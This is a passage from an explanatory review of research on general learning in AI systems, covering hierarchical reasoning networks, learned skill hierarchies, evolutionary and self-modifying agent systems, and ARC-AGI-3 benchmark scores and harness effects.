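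They suggest that the identifier acts as a key that retrieves a stored program for the puzzle, which the rest of the network then carries out. This is plausible, but a score of zero is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because without the right identifier TRM has only a single grid and no information about the rule. A person who saw only the test grid would fail too, however many general skills they had. The result confirms that TRM takes the rule from the identifier, but it doesn't show whether the programs for different puzzles share parts.

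The same analysis weakens the idea that TRM solves puzzles through a long chain of reasoning. After the first of its four recursion steps, 38.25% of TRM's answers were already correct, and the remaining steps added only about 2 points. TRM gained more from voting. It normally attempts 1,000 rotated, shifted and recoloured versions of each puzzle and submits the most common answer. With only one version, it scored 29.25%. Roye-Azar and colleagues studied one copy of TRM on one set of puzzles, and they caution that other copies may behave differently.

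### Two levels with changing roles

HRM's levels could still have learned a useful division of labour, even if a simpler network does as well. Wang and colleagues present some evidence that they did. While HRM solved Sudokus, its high-level state varied in about 90 independent directions and its low-level state in about 30, a ratio of about 3. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower regions of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such difference, so training had produced it. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. It also doesn't show what either state does.

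In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Rodrigues and Kang investigated this by interfering with HRM's states while it worked. They first compared HRM with other networks on 500 hard Sudokus. Two recurrent transformers with a single state solved 51.4% and 48.4% of the puzzles, about the same as HRM, while an ordinary transformer that ran once solved almost none. The comparison slightly favours the single-state networks, because their scores are the best from several points in training, chosen on the same 500 puzzles. The better one fell to 25.4% with further training. Even so, the comparison shows no clear advantage from HRM's second level.

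They then copied one of HRM's states from one puzzle into another partway through solving. In Sudoku, copying the high-level state at the fifth step cut the share of correct squares by about 61 percentage points and moved the answer closer to the solution of the puzzle the state came from. Copying the low-level state cut the share by only about 2 points. The high-level state evidently holds the developing solution, as Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed.

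In mazes, the roles were different. Copying the low-level state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onwards. Copying the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it reduced the share by 26 points. The developing path is therefore mainly in the low-level state, the supposed worker, while the high-level state, the supposed planner, matters most when the network produces its answer.

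The names "high-level" and "low-level" describe how often each part of HRM updates, not what it does. Flexible roles could help a single network handle many kinds of task. But HRM was trained separately on Sudoku and mazes, so the results don't show one hierarchy adapting to both.

Rodrigues and Kang also looked for smaller reusable parts in HRM. A simple classifier could detect from either state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a digit clashed with another in its row. But HRM did no worse without the direction the classifier relied on than without a random direction, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that HRM has a component for checking rows. They also used a method that breaks the network's activity into many candidate features. Removing the 50 most active features cut Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones cut it by 3.4. HRM may still contain reusable parts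 in a form that these methods don't detect, but nobody has yet identified one.

### Goals inside a network that predicts actions

The best evidence for reusable skills comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025). Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues took a different approach by looking for a hierarchy that a network had already learned. The group works at Google and includes Agüera y Arcas, who argues that general AI is already here.

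The researchers used two simulated worlds. In one, an agent moves around a grid of 49 squares and must visit coloured squares in a certain order while avoiding walls. In the other, a four-legged robot called the "ant" does the same on a smaller grid and has to control eight joints. They recorded expert agents doing such tasks and trained a network to predict each next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. The recordings had no rewards and no labels showing which colour the expert was heading for.

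The network had apparently learned to infer where the expert was going, which helps in predicting the expert's next move. In the grid world, a simple classifier could identify the current target about half the time from the network's internal activity in the middle and later layers, compared with 30% in earlier layers. The classifier became more confident as the expert moved and its destination became clearer.

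The researchers then tested whether they could use this information to control the network. For each target, they trained a small adjustment to the activity in the network's middle layers. By switching these adjustments on in the right order, they got the network to complete sequences longer than any in its training data. At this stage, they supplied the targets themselves.

The next step removed those labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce a code that steers the first. At each step it mixes the old code with a new one:

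code = β × (new code) + (1 − β) × (old code).

The metacontroller keeps its current code when the switch β is near 0 and replaces it with a new one when β is near 1. It was trained to help the first network, whose parameters stayed fixed, predict the experts' actions. A penalty on the information in new codes favored keeping a code over changing it. After training, the switch moved almost only when the expert changed targets, though no labels had marked those moments.

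In Sutton's terms, each code selects a policy and the switch supplies the termination condition. There is no separate initiation set.

### Learning a new sequence from one reward

Kobayashi and colleagues then set a task that was much harder to learn. In the grid world, the experts' recordings had covered 16 sequences, each joining three pairs of colours. The new task joined six pairs, drawn from the same four used in the recordings, but it required moves between pairs that appeared in none of the 16 sequences. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise, and visiting a wrong colour ended the attempt.

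When it chose one action at a time, the pretrained network completed the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. With the metacontroller, the agent chose a code, followed it until the switch changed, and then chose another. If each code led to one of the four pairs, there would be only 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences to try. This agent learned to complete the new task most of the time in both worlds.

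The researchers compared it with four alternatives, each over 30 runs.

| Alternative | What was different | Result within a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard method for language models | reinforced single actions, with no metacontroller | failed |
| CompILE, an older hierarchical method | found segments in the recordings without using a pretrained network | failed |
| Constant switching | chose a new code at every step | succeeded occasionally at first but did not improve |
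| Joint training | kept changing the first network while the metacontroller trained | failed |

These controls are well chosen. GRPO started from the same pretrained network, so pretraining alone can't explain the success. The agent that switched constantly could also steer the network and sometimes reached the reward, but could not learn from these successes. This fits the idea that long-lasting choices help an agent work out which of its decisions mattered, as well as explore.

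The codes were less reliable when the researchers tested them one at a time. They collected codes that had led the ant to a particular colour, then switched to one partway through a run on a different layout. The ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. When the test required a move between two colours that never occurred in the recordings, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes therefore carry over to new situations, but they usually fail. The researchers sampled these codes at random and did not train the agent to choose between them, which probably lowered the figures.

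The setting is also very favourable to hierarchy. The researchers built every task from the same few targets, and the experts had already practised reaching all of them. Each world had only one new task, which consisted entirely of familiar parts in a new order. The ant's success rates are relative to an expert that completed the new task about 70% of the time. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the experiments were so controlled, and have not yet applied the method to a large language model.

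### Built-in and learned hierarchy

The joint-training control bears on whether hierarchy should come from the design or from learning. That agent had the same two-level design as the successful one, but its first network kept changing while the metacontroller trained, and in the grid world it had no pretraining. In most versions, the switch moved only once, at the start, so the agent had two levels but no separate skills. The useful division into targets came from learning to predict the experts, and the metacontroller could find it only when the first network stayed fixed.

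Design still mattered, since the agent that could not hold on to a code also failed. The researchers built in the ability to make lasting choices but let the network learn which choices to make. Wang and colleagues likewise fixed how often each level of HRM updates and let training determine what each level does. But they trained HRM from scratch on a narrow set of puzzles, with an arbitrary label for each ARC-AGI task, so it had little opportunity to learn parts that would work on other problems. Their results don't show whether two built-in levels would help a network with broad pretraining.

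Language models learn from far more varied material than the grid-world network did, because people's writing is full of goals and the steps they take to reach them. A model that predicts such text may learn reusable parts as that network did, but they would be harder to find. In the grid world, the researchers knew where each part began and ended because they had designed the tasks that way. But someone fetching a cup might open the door while looking for the light switch, so there may be no single correct place to divide the task.

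## Whether evolutionary methods produce general learners

Kobayashi and colleagues had their agent learn part of its hierarchy. Some researchers want to automate much more, including the network's design, the way it learns and the tasks it practises. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls such a system an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA. An outer search, which may be slow and wasteful, would look for a learner that needs few examples, much as evolution took a very long time to produce animals that learn quickly.

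### The argument from natural evolution

Clune argues partly from the history of machine learning, in which learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. Programmers once wrote the edge and texture detectors that vision programs relied on, but since about 2012 networks have learned better ones from data. Clune expects the same to happen to network designs and learning methods.

Clune also calls this "the only approach that we are certain can work", because natural selection, though a simple process, started with the simplest replicators and eventually produced the human mind.

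Evolution produced intelligence on Earth, which shows that it can happen but not how likely it is. Anyone who asks this question must live on a planet where it happened. If it happened on just one living planet in a trillion, the people there would still see what we see. We therefore can't infer from the history of life on Earth whether a software version of evolution would need a few runs or a trillion.

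The obvious objection is that an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would need too much computation, and Clune raises it himself. Natural evolution ran on a whole planet for billions of years. He hopes researchers can identify what made it work and copy only that, which he predicts would reduce the computation by orders of magnitude. But he calls the amount an AI-GA would need an open question, and he accepts that the hand-designed approach might produce general AI first because it needs less computation.

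Clune thinks the hardest part is choosing the environments in which the learners develop. An agent that plays Go against itself forever will never learn to drive or write poetry, because Go requires neither skill. Rewarding intelligence directly doesn't work either. If someone tried to breed intelligent bacteria by giving them IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero, so the breeder couldn't tell which ones to select.

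Clune therefore favours a process that keeps generating new environments as its agents improve. In POET, which he helped to develop, the environments are obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. The program copies a course that its current agent handles well, changes it slightly, and keeps the new version only if it is neither too hard for every agent nor too easy. The best agent for the new course then trains on it. Agents can also move between courses, so an agent that developed on one course may replace an agent that is stuck on another.

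POET's courses differ only in their hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could never produce an environment with a door or a chessboard. A less restricted generator could produce any environment, but most would be useless, and Clune doesn't know what the generator should be rewarded for. His best suggestion is to favour environments that show positive transfer, where agents trained in other environments learn faster than beginners do.

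Clune insists that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", because the outer search could use gradient descent or another method instead. An AI-GA could therefore succeed without showing anything special about evolution. When an experiment combines evolution with other methods, we need to know what evolution contributed.

### PathNet

PathNet, a DeepMind system, uses evolution to choose which parts of a network to train and gradient descent to train them. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) present it as a first step towards one giant network that many users would train on their own tasks. They think AGI may plausibly require such a network, because it could reuse what it had learned from earlier tasks when learning new ones.

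The version for Atari games has four layers, each with ten modules, which are small networks in their own right. A pathway uses up to four modules in each layer. There are 210 ways to choose four modules from ten, so there are 210⁴, or about 1.9 billion, pathways of the largest size. The list of modules in a pathway is its genotype. For instance, the list might begin with modules 2, 5, 7 and 9 in the first layer. Training on two games works as follows:

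1. The software creates 64 random pathways and assigns each to a "worker", a process that plays the game.
2. Each worker plays ten rounds of the game using its pathway, while gradient descent adjusts the modules on it. The total reward is the pathway's fitness.
3. The worker then holds a tournament, comparing its fitness with that of 20 other workers chosen at random. If any did better, it replaces its own pathway with a copy of the best one.
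4. Mutation changes the copy slightly. Each module number has a small chance of moving up or down by one or two, so module 5 might become module 7.
5. These rounds continue until the training period ends, by which time most pathways have usually converged on one. The software freezes the parameters on the best pathway and resets all the others to random values.
6. It creates 64 new random pathways and evolves them on the second game. The frozen pathway stays active, so the new ones can use its results but can't change it.

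Freezing prevents the network from forgetting the first game. To test whether learning the first game also helped with the second, Fernando and colleagues tested 36 pairs, with three games as the first and twelve as the second. They measured the average score during training on the second game, relative to a network that had learned only that game. PathNet averaged 1.33, while ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps training the same network on the second game, averaged 1.16.

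Much of this advantage comes from one pair of games. After learning *River Raid*, PathNet scored 6.86 on *Robotank*, and fine-tuning scored 4.75. Without that pair, the averages fall to about 1.17 for PathNet and 1.05 for fine-tuning. PathNet learned more slowly than the single-game network in 11 of the 36 pairs, and on *Star Gunner* it scored only a quarter to a half as much. Each figure also comes from the best run in a search over settings, and PathNet had more chances of a lucky run because the researchers tried 243 settings for it and 45 for the other networks.

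The results on three 3D games were similar. PathNet averaged 1.26 and fine-tuning 1.00, but PathNet scored 2.95 on one pair of games and averaged about 0.93 on the other five pairs.

PathNet also needed a separate output layer for each task. Each new output layer starts untrained, so PathNet can't play a new game well until it has practised it. At most, the shared modules help it learn more from that practice.

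PathNet's advantage also depended on resetting the unused parameters after the first game, which gave it fresh modules to train. Fernando and colleagues found that without this reset, it did no better than fine-tuning. They didn't compare it with a network that had a frozen pathway and fresh modules but no evolution, so the speed-up can't confidently be credited to evolution. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could choose the pathways instead.

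Evolution can also set a network's parameters directly, without gradient descent. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (2014), Matthew Hausknecht, Joel Lehman, Risto Miikkulainen and Peter Stone tested four evolutionary methods on 61 Atari games, and the evolved players beat human high scores on three of them. But the team produced a separate player for each game, as the DQN researchers did.

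### Populations of agents in XLand

DeepMind's XLand project came closer to what Clune had proposed, because it trained a population of agents on games that software generated. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes XLand as a simulated 3D world with ramps, coloured floors and movable objects. Each player has a goal that combines simple conditions using "and", "or" and "not". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else to see an opponent. The researchers calculate that this allows more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

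An agent observes the world from its own position and receives its goal as an input. It can therefore attempt a new game immediately, without the new output layer that PathNet would need. It never observes its reward, so it has to infer from the image whether it has met the goal.

The training has three levels:

- Reinforcement learning adjusts each agent's parameters from second to second.
- Over hours, software chooses which games each agent practises. It accepts a game only if the agent hasn't mastered it but clearly does better than a player that moves at random. Evolution works at this level too. When one agent outperforms another across the board, a copy of it replaces the weaker one, and the software mutates the copy's settings, such as how hard its practice games should be.
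- Over days, a new population replaces the old one, and its members begin by imitating the best agent so far. The researchers trained five such generations.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, none of which it had trained on. Stooke and colleagues checked the rest and found that people couldn't have solved them either. Earning some reward is a low bar because the agent only has to meet the goal for a single moment, so the researchers also compared its scores with the best that any mixture of their trained agents could achieve. It reached at least 82% of that level on nine-tenths of the games, and its median was 112%. These figures don't compare the agent with people.

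The researchers also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent could play both without practice. In one test it had to reach a higher floor in a world without ramps, a kind of world that could never occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. It failed when a task required several ramps. It also walked into pits it couldn't climb out of, because none of its training worlds had contained pits.

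On a selection of these tasks, 30 minutes of further training raised the agent's average score from 39% to 77% of the maximum. An agent trained from scratch for the same time scored 9% and usually earned nothing. This is strong evidence of transfer, though the first agent had already practised about 700,000 games.

The held-out games used the same controls, physics, objects and building blocks as the training games, and their goals combined the same set of roughly 200 conditions. Hide and seek was absent from training, but the agent had practised games in which its goal was to see the other player while that player was trying to do something else. XLand therefore shows that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts in one world, but not that it could learn an Atari game or anything else outside that world.

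Stooke and colleagues also tested what each part of the training contributed. They measured the score that an agent reached or exceeded on 90% of the games. When they replaced the evolving population with eight agents that trained separately, the best agent's score fell by about 20%. When they stopped matching the practice games to the agent's ability, it fell by about 65%. The choice of tasks therefore contributed much more than evolution did, as Clune had expected.

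In 2023, DeepMind trained another agent, AdA, on a larger version of XLand. AdA had several attempts at each unfamiliar task and, without changing its parameters, could use its memory of earlier attempts to do better on later ones. This is closer to learning a new task than what the 2021 agent did, but the tasks were still all within XLand.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Recent work applies evolution to the software around a language model without changing the model itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a program that edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

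It had an advantage on such exercises because getting better at programming also made it better at improving its own code. That wouldn't be true if the task were writing poetry. The instructions on what to improve were also written by people for programming tasks, and it couldn't change them.

In *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026 and revised in November, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, including Clune, set out to remove both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent does the job, such as reviewing a paper, and the meta agent edits the code. Because the meta agent can edit any part of the program, it can also change how it makes later edits. Both parts use language models whose parameters never change.

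The process begins with one very simple program. At each step, the software picks a parent from an archive of all the programs so far, the parent writes a modified version of itself, and the new program joins the archive with its test score. The chance of picking a program is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n),

where α is the program's score, m is the average score of the best three programs, and n is the number of working offspring it already has. A program that scores 0.1 above m and has four offspring gets a weight of about 0.15. One that scores 0.1 below m and has none gets about 0.27, so the software is nearly twice as likely to pick it. This keeps the search from concentrating on a few early successes.

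Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 steps on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns. The programs practised writing rewards for walking forwards, and in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The table shows median scores on the final tests over five runs.

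| Version | What was different | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | nothing removed | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed meta agent | the original meta agent wrote every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | each new program replaced its parent | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | used instructions meant for programming tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Customised Darwin Gödel Machine | people rewrote the instructions for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

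The obvious reward for the robot is the height of its body, but this teaches it to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The hyperagents almost always found rewards that taught it to jump.

The zeros for paper review are misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting program scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Guessing between "accept" and "reject" should be right about half the time, and one version that accepted nearly every paper scored 0.49, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format. A reviewing program that other researchers had written by hand scored 0.630, which is within the hyperagents' margin of error of 0.590 to 0.750. The lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant on either task. The hyperagents did roughly as well as versions that people had adapted to the task, without anyone having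 to adapt them.

### From paper review to grading mathematics

The best evidence of generality comes from a task not used in those runs. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, and had them build a program to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They allowed 50 steps and kept the meta agent fixed, so the result would depend on what that agent had already learned about making improvements.

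The resulting graders agreed with expert grades 63% of the time. With the original meta agent, the median was zero, again because of the answer format. The researchers then transferred each part separately. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave an improvement of 0.62, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10. Most of what carried over was a better way of improving programs, not skill at reviewing papers.

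The evolved meta agents had added tools to record how each version scored and what had gone wrong. In one note, an agent wrote that an attempt to make the reviewer less harsh had gone too far, and proposed stricter criteria for the next version. Keeping such records should be useful for almost any task with a score.

Transfer mainly gave the hyperagents a head start. After 200 steps in which the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The system also improved a good human-built grader, raising its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

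Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred steps, and people still chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents. In a further experiment, programs that could rewrite that rule did better than with random picking and worse than with the researchers' formula, though neither difference was significant. The comparisons count steps rather than computation, and an evolved program may call its language model more often than a simple one. In paper review, the model may have memorized some of the conferences' decisions, since they are public.

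### Separating evolution from the frozen model

The range of tasks a hyperagent can attempt comes mostly from its language models, because they could already read a research paper, write code and follow a proof before the search began. GPT-4o reviewed the papers, o4-mini graded the mathematics, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the reward functions and edited the programs. Evolution changed only the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, its memory and the information it receives between steps.

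The models also shape the evolution itself. PathNet mutates by changing a module number at random, whereas in Hyperagents each mutation is an edit by a language model that can read the code and the earlier test results. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that older self-modifying programs had to search through huge numbers of low-level changes, and that language models greatly narrow the search. When Zhang and colleagues let the programs rewrite the rule for picking parents, every run produced a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method from 2002 that was very probably in the model's training data. The record-keeping and notes are also common practice among programmers, so the search may have been selecting from ideas the model had already learned.

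Evolution still made a difference, since the versions without an archive or with a fixed meta agent did much worse. But all the versions used the same language models, so comparing them can't show how much of the result depends on the models.

A better experiment would vary both the harness and the model. Researchers could test a simple harness that already gives answers in the right format and an evolved one, each with a weaker and a stronger model, on a kind of task that neither harness was built for. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented).

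| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 50 | 60 |
| Evolved harness | 55 | 75 |

The stronger model alone adds 10 points and the evolved harness alone adds 5, but together they add 25. The other 10 come from combining them, so no single percentage would describe evolution's share. The evolved harness would contain something general if it helped several unrelated models on several new kinds of task. If it helped only the model it evolved with, it would more likely be correcting that model's particular faults.

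Two further controls would test the search. In the first, the language model would write many separate edits of the starting program, on the same total budget as the evolutionary run, and the researchers would keep the one that scored best in validation. If that edit did as well as the evolved program, building on earlier versions would be unnecessary. In the second, a weaker model would write the edits while the models doing the tasks stayed the same. If progress stopped, the search would depend on the editing model's knowledge, and the result would be poor evidence for Clune's claim that a simple process can produce a general learner from a simple start.

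## Whether systems can learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test so far of whether AI systems learn new tasks as efficiently as people do, but its results also make it hard to separate a model's ability from the effect of its harness. ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

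### Games without instructions

The earlier ARC-AGI puzzles come with worked examples of the rule, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games with no examples. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win.

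One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer has to press keys to find out which coloured shape they control, what happens when they meet a guard and how the patrols move. Nothing changes on the screen until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", to limit how much a player's earlier knowledge could help.

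They also tried to make each game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. This check is lenient. If two games each needed a 100-line program, they would pass with a joint program of 120 lines, even though they would have 80 lines in common.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games for its annual competition and 55 to test commercial models. The second group is "semi-private" because the models run on their developers' servers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires developers to agree not to keep the data.

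Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still train it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with the older puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of numbers, its reasoning referred to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

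To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

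### The scoring rule

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. For each level it completes,

level score = (h ÷ a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. A system that beats the baseline can score at most 1.15 on a level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score.

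Suppose four people finish the fifth level of a game in 18, 20, 24 and 31 actions. The baseline is then 24. A model that takes 30 actions scores (24 ÷ 30)² = 0.64 on the level. Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes 48 actions, twice the baseline, scores 0.25 rather than 0.5. The testers stop a model when it has used five times the baseline, at which point finishing the level would score only 0.04.

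Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, so a model that completes level five at human speed gets the maximum for that level, which is 5 ÷ 21 of the game's score, or 23.8 points out of 100. The model that took 30 actions gets 15.2 of those points. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that never finishes level six gets at most 15 ÷ 21, or 71%. The final score is the average over all the games.

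The baseline for each level is the median for only the people who completed it, so a model has to match those who succeeded. But the baseline is easier to match than it could be, because participants earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves. They had little reason to think hard before each move. On the hardest levels, the baseline can depend on only two people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the standard and switched to the median because one lucky run could distort the second-best result. The switch and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

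### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC Prize announced the test, it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. Its April technical report gives slightly different figures for the models, with Claude Opus 4.6 leading at 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize, its *Results* page and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the competition results that it released in December.

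| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the first Astra's 62.7%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which came from different tests. An eightfold rise in under two months is still remarkable.

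Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, in a run with the adapter that scored 98.6%. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. In a separate test, Astra was allowed to write and run code. In the maze game it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for the combat rules, for the patrols and for comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to what researchers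 hoped for from world models, except that Astra built its models during play, without changing its parameters.

Smaller models have not caught up on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. A different harness might have helped them, but the gap between the two benchmarks is very large. A model can be good at inferring a rule from the examples it is given and still be poor at discovering a rule on its own.

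### What a model remembers between moves

The harness sends a language model a new request for each move, and the model's only record of what happened earlier is what that request contains. Current models usually generate private reasoning before they answer, so the harness has to either keep that reasoning for the next request or discard it.

ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning between requests. The visible reply carries over, so the model can include notes in it, but has to select what to record. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer supplies. It preserves the private reasoning between requests, in a form that the testers can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary.

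OpenAI had tested these two features in July, after Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the records of Sol's games showed two problems. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it worked out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 screens. In a long game, Sol lost the moves from which it had learned the rules.

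With both features switched on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. Its parameters were the same in both tests, so it must have had more ability than its first score showed. OpenAI doesn't report a score for each feature alone, so it's unclear which one mattered more.

ARC Prize's results for Astra provide some evidence on whether systems can learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people. Developers let users set how much private reasoning a model does, and ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings.

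| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning set to "none", the adapter should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet it still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of a long history therefore probably accounts for much of the gain. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. Perhaps it reasoned in the visible reply instead, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences in the adapter column may be due to chance.

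### Which score measures the model

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness partly because it gives every model the same conditions, so a difference in scores can't come from one company's better software. Deciding what to remember is also part of the ability that ARC Prize wants to test. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes.

It also has evidence that scores achieved with harnesses can mislead. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness can contain its designers' ideas about how to play, in which case the score partly reflects those ideas.

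That is a strong objection to a harness built for these games, but OpenAI's two features were not designed for them. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it uses the same features in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. Any customer can switch them on. In OpenAI's view, a test without these features measures a product that nobody uses. The Decoder reported that OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude.

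The human comparison favours OpenAI. ARC Prize writes that people and models received the same information, but the people in San Francisco didn't have to forget their thoughts after every key press. Someone who did would need to write down the rules, the plan and the reasons for both before each move, and would probably do much worse. A test of whether a system learns a game as efficiently as a person should let the system have a working memory, as the person does, so the adapter score is the better measure. The Standard score is better for comparing how well each company's model copes with minimal help. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads without it.

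TNW writes that "the thing that scored 99.9% is an assembled system", while OpenAI sells a model. But a model needs some harness to play a game, and the Standard harness also involves choices about what to keep. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which is more useful than reporting only one.

Results from other harnesses suggest that newer models may not explain the whole rise. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both older than Astra, Schema scored 99% on the public games in July. That score overstates the system's ability, because the designers could study these games, and they reran the lowest-scoring ones with a second model and kept the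 better score. Even so, models older than Astra could evidently do much of what the games require when software organised their work, whereas Astra needed only general-purpose memory.

Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the harness that suits it least. This is the lower of its two main scores, but it still compares well with ordinary people. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, because so many people didn't finish. The comparison assumes the two sets are about equally hard. ARC Prize's April report calls the public games easier, but its testing policy calls them harder.

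### What the score leaves out

People who define intelligence as efficient learning, as Chollet does, would expect a system that had merely collected skills to need much more practice than a person in an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game. Every model did until the summer of 2026, but Astra needed about half as many actions as people did. The claim that language models learn new tasks inefficiently can now hold only for tasks unlike these games, or for resources other than actions.

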